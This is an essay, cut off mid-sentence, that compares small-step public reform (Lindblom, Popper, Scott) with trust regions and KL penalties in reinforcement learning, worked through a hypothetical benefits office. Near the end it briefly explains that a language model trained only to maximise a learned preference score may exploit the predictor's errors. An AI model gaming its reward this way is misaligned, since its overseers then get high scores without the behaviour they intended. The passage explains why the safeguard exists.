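# Bounded policy updates in machine learning compared with incremental reform in public policy

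## What small-step reformers advise and how a machine learns a policy

Incrementalism is the view that governments do and should make policy through small changes to what is already in force, then correct those changes based on experience. Political theorists developed it in the mid-twentieth century, largely in opposition to comprehensive planning. Their central claim was that nobody understands a society well enough to redesign it.

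Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs improve from data. In one form of it, reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Researchers call the resulting rule a policy, the same word that officials use. Several of their methods look similar to small-step reform because they restrict how far a revised policy may depart from an earlier one. A trust region keeps the new policy within a set distance of the earlier one. A KL penalty lowers the new policy's training score as that distance grows. Conservative offline methods learn only from existing records, without new trials, and discourage actions that rarely appear in those records.

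If incremental reform is similar enough to bounded policy updates in machine learning, public offices could borrow exact limits and even guarantees from the formal methods. Otherwise, officials who adopt a numerical limit on change may feel safer than they are. How similar the two are depends first on why reformers wanted small steps, and their reasons differed.

### Lindblom, Popper and Scott

Charles Lindblom, a political economist at Yale University, gave the best-known account of incrementalism in *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959). The paper begins with an administrator who has to set policy on inflation. The administrator could rank every relevant value (such as full employment, reasonable profits, and the safety of small savings), lay out every possible policy from strict central control to a wholly free market, and choose the one that attains the most of these values. Lindblom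 called this the "root" method because it starts from fundamentals each time. Alternatively, the administrator could aim for level prices, keep a few other goals in view, compare the policy in force with a few close alternatives, choose one, and repeat. Lindblom called this the "branch" method or, more formally, successive limited comparison.

The University of Utah's teaching page *Muddling Through* sets out Lindblom's list of differences between the root and branch methods. Under the root method, an analyst settles values first and then looks for means, takes every important factor into account, and often relies heavily on theory. Under the branch method, an official chooses values and policies together and knowingly leaves out important outcomes, alternatives and values. The official also judges a policy by whether people agree on it, rather than by whether it suits agreed ends.

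The root method has a compact mathematical form. Cox (2019), in *Muddling-Through and Deep Learning for Managing Large-Scale Uncertain Risks*, writes it as

max R(*a*) over all *a* in *A*,

where *A* is the set of feasible policies and R(*a*) is the expected benefit of policy *a*. Lindblom's complaint then touches every part of the expression. Officials cannot list *A*. They do not know R, and they do not agree on it. Often no single person has the authority to carry out the maximisation.

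Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, argued the case at more length using the United States federal budget. The budget document ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of committee hearings, and covered about $70 billion of spending. No committee could make all the comparisons needed for a real overview. Dividing the work among subcommittees reduces the problem but does not remove it, because someone still has to coordinate the parts. Lindblom suspected that attempting a more ambitious overview would make matters worse by overtaxing people further. He quoted Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that pioneered such analysis, who said that a simple model can capture most of what matters for traffic on the George Washington Bridge but almost none of what matters in a major foreign-policy decision.

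His other reason was that people can weigh values more easily by comparing concrete policies than in the abstract. Few people can say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment, but people can choose between two policies that offer slightly different amounts of each. Shoppers do the same when they compare two purchases without first listing all their preferences.

Lindblom favours small steps mainly because they reduce the analysis an official must do. If two policies differ in one respect, the official needs to study only that respect. Lindblom admitted that this leads officials to neglect some values, but answered that other people may defend them. In his example, a president's advisers plan a highway programme without considering toll-road profits or church attendance. Toll-road authorities object in Congress, and years later churchmen notice that people are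 out driving on Sundays and look for a remedy. This safeguard depends on many people watching the policy's effects, and it works only if one of them notices what the official's analysis left out.

Lindblom also wrote, in a passage that Cox quotes, that a policy maker who moves in small steps "avoids serious lasting mistakes", partly by learning from experience and partly by correcting missteps fairly quickly. Cox points out that this is optimistic when a single misstep could be ruinous, a possibility Lindblom did not dwell on.

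The philosopher Karl Popper had given similar advice, based on his study of scientific method. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued for "piecemeal social engineering" over redesigning a whole society from a blueprint. He saw a reform as an experiment in which the reformer predicts a result, compares it with what happens and watches for unwanted side effects. If everything changes at once, nobody can trace a bad result to its cause and learn from it. His political objection was that redesigning a whole society requires concentrated power, and people who hold such power tend to silence the complaints that would show them the plan is failing. He advised reformers to fight the most urgent evils rather than pursue an ideal society, because people agree more readily on which problems are causing harm than on what the ideal would be.

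Popper's examples include health insurance, unemployment insurance and arbitration courts, none of which is small in money or in the number of people affected. He limits how much a reformer changes at once, relative to what anyone can learn from the outcome. A reform that affects millions of people could meet this limit if its effects can be traced, while a modest package of twelve simultaneous changes might not.

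James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist, came to the subject by studying large state schemes that failed. Near the end of *Seeing Like a State* (1998), his book on those schemes, he offers four rules of thumb. *Take small steps*, Working Library's reading note on the book, reproduces them with Scott's reasons.

Scott's first rule is to take small steps. Planners should presume that they cannot know what an intervention will do, so they should make a small move, stand back and observe before planning the next. He illustrated the advantage of smallness with an image from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, in which a mouse walks away from a fall down a deep mineshaft that would kill a rat. The second rule is to favour interventions that can be undone, and Scott cited the conservationist Aldo Leopold's advice to tinkerers to keep all the parts. The third is to plan on surprises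 by choosing designs that can accommodate them, such as land prepared to grow any of several crops or housing that can adapt as families change. The last is to plan on human inventiveness, by assuming that people who join the project later will have or develop the experience to improve on it. This rule draws on what Scott called metis, practical local knowledge that is hard to write down as rules.

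Scott was right to list reversibility separately from smallness. Lindblom's theory tends to treat them as one, and critics have objected. *Assessing incrementalism*, a later appraisal of the theory's assumptions, finds that work on path dependency has challenged the belief that governments can reverse incremental decisions. Path dependency means that early choices make it harder to change course later. A department that hires and trains staff for a modest new task has made a small change, but undoing it means dismissing people. Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, a university teaching text, mentions a more familiar complaint, which is citizens' frustration at how slowly incremental government moves.

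Lindblom wants small steps so that people can carry out the comparisons, Popper so that they can trace results to causes, and Scott so that they can survive mistakes. A formal limit on change could serve one of these purposes without serving another.

### A benefits office as a learning problem

Suppose a benefits office handles one class of claims, such as those from people whose monthly earnings vary. It checks a random 20% of these claims by hand and pays the rest without a check. The managers are considering raising the share to 30%. This is a branch-method choice because they are comparing two neighbouring policies. They need to study only what the extra ten checks in every hundred claims would do, and can leave aside whether the benefit should exist at all.

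Reinforcement learning deals with problems in which a decision-maker must choose repeatedly and each choice may affect what comes later. In the standard arrangement, as Murphy (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning*, the decision-maker is called the agent, and it acts on an environment, which is everything outside it. At each step, the policy maps the agent's current state to an action, the environment responds with a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

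In the office, the state is what the staff know when a claim arrives, perhaps the declared earnings and the length of the queue. The two actions are checking the claim and paying it unchecked. Under the present policy, staff check each claim in the class with probability 0.2 and pay it unchecked with probability 0.8. A policy in this sense can depend on the state, so under a more elaborate one, staff might check more often when earnings have just jumped.

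The reward is a number that scores the result of each action. For the office it might be the wrong payments that a check prevents, less the staff time it takes and the harm of delay to honest claimants. Somebody has to decide how many pounds a family's extra week of waiting counts for, and the mathematics gives no help with that. Rewards arrive over time, so researchers add them into a return, the discounted sum

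r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

in which r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one period later and so on, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that the move to 30% costs the office £10,000 for training in the first month and saves £4,000 in each of the next three. With a monthly γ of 0.95 the return is about £840, and the change looks worth making. With a γ of 0.9 it is about −£244. The facts are identical in both cases, so the verdict turns on a parameter that someone chose.

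In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) translates several terms that have different meanings in the two fields. To an economist, a "model" is a set of testable restrictions on preferences, beliefs and data, while to a reinforcement learning researcher it is the probabilities of the next state, together with the reward. In reinforcement learning, "prediction" means estimating the expected return of a fixed policy, and "control" means finding the policy with the highest one. Rawat also notes that reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally had a simulator and could generate millions of trials at almost no cost. The benefits office, by contrast, has one stream of real claimants.

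Cox describes two common ways for a program to improve its policy. One keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After every trial, it adjusts the estimate by a fraction of the gap between the expected reward and the reward received. This fraction is called the learning rate. If the office expects a check to bring a net £12, the latest one brings £20 and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate rises to £12.80, so one lucky check changes it only a little. The full rule also counts the estimated value of the state that follows.

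The other approach, the policy gradient, adjusts the policy directly. It estimates how a slight change in the policy would affect the expected reward, then moves the policy some distance in the direction that increases the reward. Suppose the office checks a share *p* of claims, a check is worth £12 on average, and a claim paid without a check has a reward of zero. The expected reward per claim is then 12*p*. The slope, 12, is positive, so the method raises *p*.

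As long as the estimate stays at £12, each round of learning raises *p*, past 30% and on until the office checks every claim. But £12 is an average from when the office checked one claim in five, so the estimate becomes doubtful as *p* moves far from 20%. If the office checked three claims in five, queues would be longer, honest claimants would wait weeks, and a check might do more harm than good.

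The trust region addresses this difficulty. It is the set of policies close enough to a reference policy that estimates made under that policy remain reliable. The reference policy is the baseline for measuring change, and may or may not be the present policy. Within the region, the program can follow its estimates. At the edge, it must stop and collect new experience. Applying this method requires a definition of "close".

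### How far 30% is from 20%

The usual measure is the KL divergence, named after the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. For a policy P and a policy Q that choose among the same actions, the divergence of P from Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(*a*) ln [P(*a*) / Q(*a*)],

where the sum runs over the actions. In words: for each action, divide its probability under P by its probability under Q, take the natural logarithm, and average the results, weighting each action by how often P takes it. The answer comes out in units called nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

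For the benefits office, the divergence of the new policy from the old is

0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) ≈ 0.122 − 0.093 ≈ 0.028 nats.

The divergence of the old policy from the new is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) ≈ −0.081 + 0.107 ≈ 0.026 nats.

By this measure, two policies are close if an auditor who sees only the office's decisions would need many of them to tell which policy is in force. If the office has moved to 30%, each claim gives the auditor on average 0.028 nats of evidence for the new policy over the old. After 100 claims that adds up to 2.8 nats, or odds of about 17 to 1.

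The order of the two policies can matter a great deal, even though the two answers for the office differ only in the third decimal place. Suppose the managers proposed to check every claim. The divergence of the new policy from the old would be ln 5, about 1.6 nats. The divergence of the old from the new would be infinite, because the office often pays without a check under the old policy and never would under the new one. A limit on the divergence of the old policy from the new therefore prevents the office from completely abandoning any existing practice, while a limit on the divergence of the new from the old allows it if the limit is loose enough.

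KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of actions change but ignores the actions' effects, which is a serious omission for a public office. The move from 20% to 30% measures 0.028 nats whether a check takes an afternoon or holds up a family's rent for six weeks. The trust region therefore comes closest to Lindblom's reason for small steps, that people know most about what lies near their present practice. It matches the mineshaft example much less closely, because Haldane's mouse survives when the fall does it little damage, and KL divergence does not measure damage. A designer can try to include damage in the reward instead.

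### Bendor and Cox on the parallel

Two scholars of public decision-making have themselves connected incrementalism to computing. One of them, Bendor, a political scientist at Stanford University, reassessed Lindblom's 1959 article in *Incrementalism* (2015), which appeared in the same journal. Lindblom's article had more than 8,400 citations by then, but Bendor called it a spent intellectual force. Incrementalism had almost disappeared from research as a complete strategy for making decisions. Bendor had written in 1995 that it was simply fading away, but by 2015 he thought that verdict badly wrong in one respect, because its components were thriving in applied fields such as computer science and operations research. He named local search (looking for improvements near the present option), iterative adaptation (adjusting repeatedly in response to results) and the pooled intelligence of many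 minds.

Bendor also observed that, in the fields that have adopted them, these components often work alongside optimisation, the choice rule of the root method. Policy gradients are an example. They search close to the present policy, as Lindblom advised, but they take their direction from an explicit numerical objective, which Lindblom thought officials seldom have. Bendor judged that Lindblom's critique of the root method had held up better than his case for the alternative, because evidence about the limits of individual minds and the force of conflicting preferences had grown stronger since 1959.

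Cox, a risk analyst, makes the stronger claim that optimisation and muddling through are compatible, and that reinforcement learning has combined them. He argues that policy gradients and related methods muddle through, because they take successive small steps guided by experience, yet for large classes of problems they reach the same policies that classical optimisation would have found. They do this without knowing beforehand how actions affect rewards, so they do not need the comprehensive knowledge that the root method demands. Other algorithms sample possible futures and study only the promising ones, which removes the need to list every alternative.

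This reply to Lindblom is about half successful. It deals with an *A* too large to search and an *R* that nobody knows in advance, but not with an *R* that people dispute, because somebody still has to define the reward the program receives after each action. Cox concedes that sufficiently different preferences may make it impossible to define a single public good, and his optimism depends on agents sharing at least some goals. He writes that his advice that agents should learn from one another applies mainly to teams that pursue the same reward. A benefits office, its claimants and the finance ministry may not pursue the same one.

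The mathematical results also have conditions. The main ones Cox gives are that learning rates stay small enough and that the problem involves no irreversible choices or fatal outcomes that would limit later exploration. Scott urged planners to look for reversible steps because so many steps are irreversible, but the convergence results assume this difficulty is absent. Rawat is more guarded about the methods in general. In problems too large for a program to store a separate value for every state, Rawat writes, they are not guaranteed to reach the best policy and can settle on a poor one without any sign that something is wrong.

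Small steps in a formal method also depend on the system responding smoothly. Cox lists several principles for safe learning, one of which is to keep policy changes small enough not to destabilise a system. He notes that this works for systems known to be free of sudden jumps. The benefits office might have such a jump. If its staff can check at most 28% of claims, moving from 20% to 27% creates no backlog, but moving to 30% creates one that grows every week.

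Cox avoids treating a ministry as an algorithm because he thinks frequent small adjustments without significant cost, delay or uncertainty are too simple a picture of most real decisions. Governments often change a policy without predicting its effects or measuring them afterwards. Officials who chose a costly course may commit more to it when the results disappoint. Some organisations suffer "policy churn", in which a new policy arrives before anyone has properly carried out and evaluated the last one. Under these conditions, policymakers learn nothing from a series of steps, however small the steps are.

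Cox does think that organisations can borrow particular habits from the algorithms. One is to separate the people who choose a change from those who judge it. Ordinary human bias is reason enough, but Cox adds a statistical reason. Anyone who uses the same data to pick the best-looking option and to estimate its value will overestimate it. In the benefits office, the managers who proposed 30% should not be the ones who report whether it worked. Another habit comes from "win or learn fast", a method used in programs where several agents learn at once. An agent makes small adjustments while it does better than expected and large ones when it does worse. Cox's version for organisations is to advance slowly and retreat quickly. This departs from a uniform rule of small steps, which would slow the retreat as much as the advance. It seems merely to formalise what Lindblom hoped for when he spoke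 of correcting missteps.

Each of the reformers' precepts has a nearest formal counterpart. The pairings are hypotheses, and some look weaker than others from the start.

| Author | Precept | Nearest formal counterpart | Where the pairing may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindblom | Compare the present policy with a few close alternatives, and repeat | Policy gradient: estimate the slope near the present policy, move, repeat | The gradient needs an agreed reward |
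| Popper | Change little enough at once to trace effects to causes | Comparing predicted with observed return after each update | Other things change in the same months |
| Scott | Take small steps, then observe | Trust region or KL penalty around a reference policy | Distance in nats is not a measure of harm |
| Scott | Favour reversibility | A known safe policy to fall back on | Restoring the old rule may not restore the old situation |
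| Scott | Plan on surprises | Pessimism: scoring an option by a low estimate of its value where records are thin | Avoiding the unknown differs from leaving room for it |
| Scott | Plan on human inventiveness | Imitation learning: copying what skilled people do | Copying captures past skill, and Scott meant future improvement |

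## Deciding whether the problem suits small steps

The managers who compare 20% with 30% are assuming, without discussing it, that a better policy lies near the present one and that a series of modest improvements will lead there. This approach is called local search, and its success depends on three conditions. First, similar policies must have similar results, so that experience at 25% is a guide to 30%. Second, the office must be able to undo a step that goes wrong. Third, the managers must see the results of each step before they choose the next. If wrong payments are discovered only at an annual audit but the managers revise the rate every quarter, they will have made three more changes before they learn anything about the first.

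Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, set out four conditions that make small steps less useful and argued that all four were implicit in Lindblom's logic. Atkinson (2011) recounts in *Lindblom's lament* that Lustick thought incrementalism worked well where the relevant quantities change continuously, without thresholds. It works less well where officials cannot divide a decision into pieces, as with a large weapons purchase, or where the budget leaves no room for trial and error. Atkinson adds that Lindblom never recommended the method for every setting, although he said little about its limits in his original article.

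### Two reforms that pay only together

Suppose the benefits office is considering two reforms. One asks claimants to report their earnings online every month instead of on paper every quarter. The other gives staff access to employers' monthly payroll records. Online reporting alone triples the number of reports, and staff cannot keep up. Payroll access alone helps little, because staff must spend hours splitting quarterly declarations into months. With both reforms, software compares the two sets of figures and flags the differences. If the present arrangement scores 0, either reform alone might score −1 and the two together +3.

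An office that improves one step at a time will never adopt both reforms. Either reform alone takes it from 0 to −1, so the managers are right to reject each one on the evidence they have. Better evaluation would lead them to the same decision, and trying either reform on a smaller scale would still produce a loss, only a smaller one. The office is at a local optimum, meaning that its current policy is better than every policy one step away but worse than one further off.

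The NK model, used in physics, biology and management, generalises this example. A decision consists of N elements, each set to 0 or 1. Each element's contribution depends on its own setting and on those of K others. The contributions are random numbers, and their average is the decision's "fitness". When K is 0, the elements do not affect one another's contributions, so improving one at a time leads to the best decision overall. As K grows, so does the number of local optima. Checking every combination becomes impractical as N grows, since 20 elements already have more than a million.

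Chanda and Yayavaram (2020), in *An Algorithm to find Superior Fitness on NK Landscapes under High Complexity*, compared five ways of searching such a model with 20 elements. Their own method sorts the elements into four clusters and accepts a change whenever the other members of the same cluster do better, even if the decision as a whole does worse. It keeps the best combination it finds along the way. It beat the other four methods when K was 8 or more, but when K was 4 or less it took many more moves and did no better. They named the method "muddling through" and took the result as support for Lindblom's view that small steps can add up to radical change.

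The support is weaker than it looks because the program could make up to 10,000 moves and pass through bad combinations without consequence before settling on the best one. In the same search, the office would spend perhaps a year at −1, with no assurance of reaching +3 afterward.

People can also take small steps when expanding how much of a problem they consider. Baumann and Siggelkow (2013), in *Dealing with complexity*, simulated a problem solver who starts with part of a system and adds the rest later. Adding the rest in smaller steps could give a distinctly better final result, though larger steps were acceptable early on. This supports widening an inquiry gradually, but it doesn't settle whether to enact the conclusions one at a time.

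### How a search for policy gets stuck

*A Model of Muddling Through* (Bendor, 1995) formalizes Lindblom's argument. In each period, a decision-maker with limited powers of analysis chooses between the status quo and one alternative, which comes from outside the model. Two of Lindblom's less disputed conjectures are that repeated attempts at the same problem help and that having several decision-makers work on it helps. Both hold in the model if different policy areas do not conflict or conflict only in certain ways. Under other realistic kinds of conflict, even these claims fail.

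A hypothetical example shows why conflict matters. Suppose each new proposal has a 30% chance of being an improvement, and officials recognise improvements. The chance of finding at least one is 83% with five independent attempts, and 97% if two teams make five each. But suppose a housing department is working just as busily on its own problem, and its successes undo some of the office's, perhaps by making the same people declare their earnings in a different format. If both then made more attempts, more improvements would be undone.

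Bendor was harsher about Lindblom's best-known claim, that searching close to the present policy is an advantage. The claim fails in many plausible settings. Suppose a nearby proposal is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1, and officials judge it correctly 90% of the time. If they adopt only the proposals they judge to be good, each nearby proposal is worth 0.4 on average. A distant proposal that is equally likely to gain 5 or lose 5 is worth 0.75 on average, even if officials judge it correctly only 65% of the time. Their accuracy on distant proposals would have to fall below 58% before nearby ones were worth more. Lindblom was right that small steps are easier to judge, but they also limit how much officials can gain by judging well.

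Bendor's decision-maker sees one alternative at a time. In *Searching for Good Policies*, Callander (2011) lets voters choose from a whole line of policies and asks whether elections will find a good one. Each policy produces an outcome, which is also a point on a line. The median voter decides every election and wants an outcome of 0. Nobody knows the full mapping from policies to outcomes, which is a random path called a Brownian motion. As policy moves along the line, the outcome drifts in one direction on average but varies unpredictably around that trend. Voters know the drift, the amount of variation and the outcome of the policy in force. Each new policy they try reveals one more point on the path.

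This set-up includes Lindblom's main premise, because uncertainty grows with distance from what people have already tried. An earlier draft, Callander (2008), also titled *Searching for Good Policies*, gives the workings. The voter's loss is the square of the outcome's distance from 0, so the value of an untried policy is

−(expected outcome)² − (variance of the outcome).

Callander's simulations use a drift of −1 and a variance of 4 for each unit of policy change. If the present outcome is 5, moving policy by *d* units gives an expected outcome of 5 − *d* and a variance of 4*d*, so the voter's expected utility is −(5 − *d*)² − 4*d*. The best choice is *d* = 3, which gives −16, compared with −25 for leaving policy unchanged. In expectation, this single move covers more than half the distance to the voter's ideal of 0, but not all of it. If the present outcome is 2 or closer to 0, no move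 is worth the risk.

Suppose the new policy produces an outcome of 8 instead of the expected 2. To have another chance at 2, the voter would have to move 6 units further. That move has a variance of 24 and is worth −28, while the old policy is worth −25, so the voter goes back to the old policy. Nobody learns anything from going back, so the voter makes the same choice at every later election and the outcome stays at 5. Any first result above 7.25 has this effect.

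Unlike the step-by-step office with its two reforms, these voters consider every policy on the line and weigh the risks correctly. They know that some policy would give exactly 0, but after one unlucky result, searching for it is no longer worth the risk. In Callander's simulations, with 10,000 runs for each of ten starting outcomes, the search got stuck in more than 17% of runs at every starting point and in as many as half at some. Voters who started at 10 ended up better off on average than those who started at 5, partly because it is tempting to return to a mediocre policy. The published paper proves that the search can stop at an arbitrarily bad outcome even when no institution blocks change.

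In this model, small steps come late. Once one trial has fallen short of 0 and another has overshot it, the path must cross 0 between them, so voters search the gap in shrinking steps. Callander points out that this pattern conflicts with Lindblom's uniform small steps and with the popular advice to feel out an issue cautiously before doing anything bold. The search relies on a path without breaks. If outcomes can jump, there may be no good policy between the two trials.

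Callander's voters care only about the present, but bold trials can also end when people look ahead. In the related model of technology in *Social Experimentation with Interdependent and Expanding Technologies* (Garfagnini and Strulovici, 2015), people do consider the future, but a bold trial eventually disappoints so badly that everyone afterwards makes only incremental changes.

### Bold trials and accumulated patches

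*Learning Through Policy Variation* (Listokin, 2008) argues that officials should often try the risky policy first, provided that they can reverse it. In Listokin's example, policy A is in force and yields $50 a year. Policy B costs $20 to introduce, with a 20% chance of yielding $120 a year and an 80% chance of yielding nothing. Its average yield is $24 a year, less than half of A's. At a discount rate of 10%, keeping A forever is worth $500. Trying B for a year, then keeping it if it works and returning to A if it does not, is worth about $586, because a failure reduces the yield for only one year while a success raises it permanently.

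The result depends on how soon officials can tell whether B works and whether they can return to A. If they need four years to tell, B's value falls just below A's. If they can never return to A, it falls to about $220. Listokin accepts that uncertainty is a reason for caution when effects are irreversible, but argues that irreversibility comes mostly from sunk costs rather than catastrophes, so policies are more reversible than people tend to think. That may be too optimistic for a benefits office. Claimants would bear the harm of the poor year, and restoring the old rule would not give a family back a home it lost during that year.

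A bold trial would at least overcome the office's two-reform problem, since the managers could adopt both reforms for a year and observe the results. Listokin likewise argues against strict gradualism on the grounds that some policies cannot be divided into smaller steps.

Small steps also have a drawback. Officials who cannot easily replace an old rule write a new one to offset it, and these patches, which researchers call kludges, slowly accumulate. *The Politics of Kludges* (Kawai and Li, 2014) models a policy as a list of rules, each of which pushes left (−1), right (+1) or neither way (0). The policy's position is the sum of the list, and its complexity is the number of rules. Officials may add a rule to the end or remove the last one, and adding is quicker.

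In one example, the list holds a single −1 rule and the official in power wants a position of +1. The official can add two +1 rules, which leaves three rules on the books, or remove the −1 and add one +1, which also takes two moves but leaves only one rule. Officials who care strongly about the position take the quicker route, which is to add. Nobody can then remove the original −1 without first removing the two rules on top of it.

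Kawai, Lang and Li (2014), in *The Dynamics of Policy Complexity*, model policies whose rules can become entangled, so that deleting one rule means deleting others too. In their model, simple policies tend to stay simple, while complex ones can become more complex. Complexity is more likely to grow when rival parties are far apart, hold power for similar lengths of time and alternate often, and when legislation is slow. They cite the United States tax code as an example of how much complexity can cost. The tax authority estimated that compliance cost more than $168 billion in 2010, or 15% of receipts.

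In the model by Kawai and colleagues, the patches would never last if there were only one policymaker, so the trouble comes from political conflict as well as small steps. But they also describe a 2011 model by Ely, in which a single adapting system keeps a poor early design indefinitely because everything added later depends on it. Ely's model is the more relevant warning for an office under one management. If the office exempts seasonal workers from checks, then resumes checks on those with two employers, then exempts some of these again, each change may be sensible and the resulting set of rules may still be worse than a fresh rule.

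### The same assumptions in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning depends on similar conditions. The convergence results that Cox cites assume that no choice is irreversible. A simulator meets this condition because a program that ruins its position can start again.

The methods also need a smooth response to small changes, but even a smooth response can mislead, as a policy gradient applied to the two reforms shows. Let the office have many districts, and let each adopt online reporting with probability *p* and payroll access with probability *q*, independently. The expected score is

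−*p*(1 − *q*) − *q*(1 − *p*) + 3*pq* = −*p* − *q* + 5*pq*.

The slope with respect to *p* is 5*q* − 1, which is negative when *q* is below 0.2 and positive when it is above. If both probabilities start at 10%, the slope is −0.5, and the program lowers them until no district has either reform. If both start at 30%, the slope is +0.5, and the program raises them until every district has both. Only the starting point differs between the two cases, so it alone decides the result. Some methods can guarantee that a small enough step will not make things worse, but this doesn't help a program stuck at 0, because staying there satisfies the guarantee.

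The trap disappears if the designer has the policy assign a separate probability to each of the four combinations, so that it can raise the chance of adopting both reforms in a district without raising the chance of adopting only one. The expected score is then three times the probability of both, minus the probability of exactly one. Shifting probability towards both always raises this score, and the program can learn to do so as long as it sometimes tries both reforms together.

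For the office, this would mean introducing both reforms together in 2% of districts, which is a small step in scale but not in content. The KL divergence of the old policy from the new is about 0.02 nats, but the divergence of the new from the old is infinite because the present policy never adopts both reforms. Any limit on the divergence in that second direction would rule out the trial. The trial may be impossible for other reasons, for instance if employers will supply payroll data only for the whole country.

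A penalty on change can also allow a move that a fixed limit forbids. Attouch and Soubeyran (2009) connected muddling through with proximal algorithms, which weigh each possible improvement against a penalty for moving to it. If the penalty is 1 per reform, adopting both still yields a net gain of 3 − 2 = 1, so the penalty allows the move, while a rule of one reform at a time forbids it. However, the program needs an estimate of the pair's value to make that comparison.

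### What a bold plan would have to know

Incrementalists can fairly object that the +3 was given in advance, while real managers have no table of scores for combinations they have never tried. The existence of a better combination somewhere doesn't by itself justify a large change, because managers would still have to find it. Suppose the office has 20 possible reforms, which make 190 pairs. If one pair gains 3 and every other pair loses 2, managers who try pairs at random will need about 95 tries on average to find the good one, for a total loss of nearly 190.

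Bendor criticized local search in his 1995 model but still recommends it as one tool among several. Clausen (2015) reports in *Jonathan Bendor* that he does so because people make many errors when they evaluate anything radically different from the status quo, and because new alternatives are easier to design when they resemble existing ones.

The objection is strong against a large change made for no particular reason, but much weaker against the two reforms. Staff who handle the forms every day could tell managers that monthly payroll figures need monthly declarations. To see this, they only need to know how two parts of their own work fit together, not have a theory of the whole benefits system.

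According to Travelwest's *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, Lindblom also replied that a quick series of small changes can transform the status quo sooner than rare large ones, because the pace of change is the size of the steps multiplied by their frequency. This is a good answer to critics who equate small steps with slowness, but it does not apply where the intermediate steps make things worse. Frequent steps also leave less time to learn from each one.

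The choice also depends on how easily officials can recognise success. *Cautious Exploitation*, a study of how organisations search, separates problems of discovery, where a good option is obvious once someone finds it, from problems of evaluation, where its merit is hard to assess. The usual case for deliberate exploration holds for problems of discovery. The benefits office has at least partly a problem of evaluation, because it can count the wrong payments it prevents fairly soon, but may need years to see how delays affect honest claimants. This difficulty in judging results also weakens Listokin's case for bold trials.

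### Signs that small steps will not work

Managers can look for most of the warning signs before they change anything.

- People who do the work say that one reform is useless without another. The office should test the two together, in a few districts if it can.
- Some quantity is close to a limit, such as the 28% of claims that staff are able to check.
- The decision does not divide, as when the office must either buy a new computer system or keep the old one.
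- Results take longer to arrive than the interval between changes. Waiting longer between steps may be enough to solve this.
- Restoring the old rule would not repair the harm. This counts against bold trials even more than against small ones, and may be a reason to study the problem further before doing either.
- The damage is growing faster than modest corrections can reduce it. Atkinson gives the collapse of a cod fishery as an example.
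- Every correction takes the form of another exception, and staff can no longer predict what removing one would do. A complete rewrite may then be safer than the next patch.

By these signs, the move from 20% to 30% suits small steps reasonably well. The managers can restore the old rate within days, they will have figures on wrong payments within months, and no second reform has to accompany the change. Staff capacity is the exception. The managers could go to 25% and then 27%, but they should hire more staff before going any further.

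## Choosing the policy from which change is measured

Suppose the managers of the benefits office have raised the share of claims they check from 20% to 26% and want to raise it further. They could measure the next change from the current 26% or from the original 20%. If nobody recorded the original practice, they might have to reconstruct it from old case files and measure from that. The choice of starting point can matter more than the size of the limit, because a limit on the distance from the latest policy, however strict, doesn't limit how far the office can move over many changes.

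### Ten small steps from 20% to 80%

Trust-region methods measure change from the latest policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known one, which limits the average KL divergence between each new policy and the one before it. The limit was 0.01 nats in experiments with simulated robots that learned to swim, hop and walk.

The latest policy is a sensible reference for this kind of problem because the program's estimates come from it, and because the original policy of a robot that starts out falling over has nothing worth keeping.

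Suppose the benefits office adopts the same limit and raises its checking rate as far as the limit allows every quarter. The first step takes it from 20% to 26%. The next eight take it to 33%, 39%, 46%, 53%, 60%, 67%, 74% and 79%, and the tenth takes it past 80%. No step exceeds 0.01 nats, yet the divergence of an 80% policy from the original is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.83 nats.

Ten steps of 0.01 nats in the same direction add up to much more than 0.10 nats when measured from the starting point, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change for small changes. Going twice as far produces about four times the divergence, and going nine times as far produces about 81 times. If the managers had applied a limit of 0.10 nats to the whole series, measured from 20%, they would have had to stop at about 41%.

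Lindblom counted such speed as a merit in his 1979 reply to critics, which Travelwest summarises, and the office's example supports him. An increase of six points a quarter is a modest reform, but in two and a half years it quadruples the number of claimants who face a check.

Whether that is good depends on what the managers compared. They made ten comparisons, each between neighbours such as 67% and 74%, and never compared 80% with 20%. They didn't need to if every step was a real improvement by the same standard, because the last policy must then be better than the first. But they may have missed harms too slight to notice in one step. If each step adds two days to an honest claimant's wait, the increase may be indistinguishable from the usual variation between quarters, but ten steps add almost three weeks. Lindblom relied on outsiders to notice what officials neglect, but outsiders who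 compare this year's waiting times only with last year's will have the same difficulty.

### Keeping the original as the reference

Developers of language models have usually measured change from a fixed policy instead. They first train a model to imitate examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then use reinforcement learning to raise its scores from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. The standard reason for adding a KL penalty at this point, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a language model trained only to maximise the predicted score may exploit the predictor's errors. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the fixed policy is typically a frozen copy of the model made after fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning.

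A fixed reference also protects abilities that the reward doesn't cover. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an objective without the penalty depends only on expected reward, not on the original model, so the program may lose much of what it could do before. The benefits office is closer to this case than to the robot that falls over, because its staff already know how to handle claims and any reward the managers write down will cover only part of that knowledge.

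The two references therefore guard against different errors. Measuring change from the latest policy keeps a program from relying on estimates made too far from that policy, an error that new data can correct. Measuring from the original policy guards against a mistake in the program's goal. New data doesn't correct that mistake, because updates based on a faulty reward will keep moving the policy in the same direction.

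Simple arithmetic shows how differently a penalty behaves under each. For a penalty of β per nat, the policy with the best total score is

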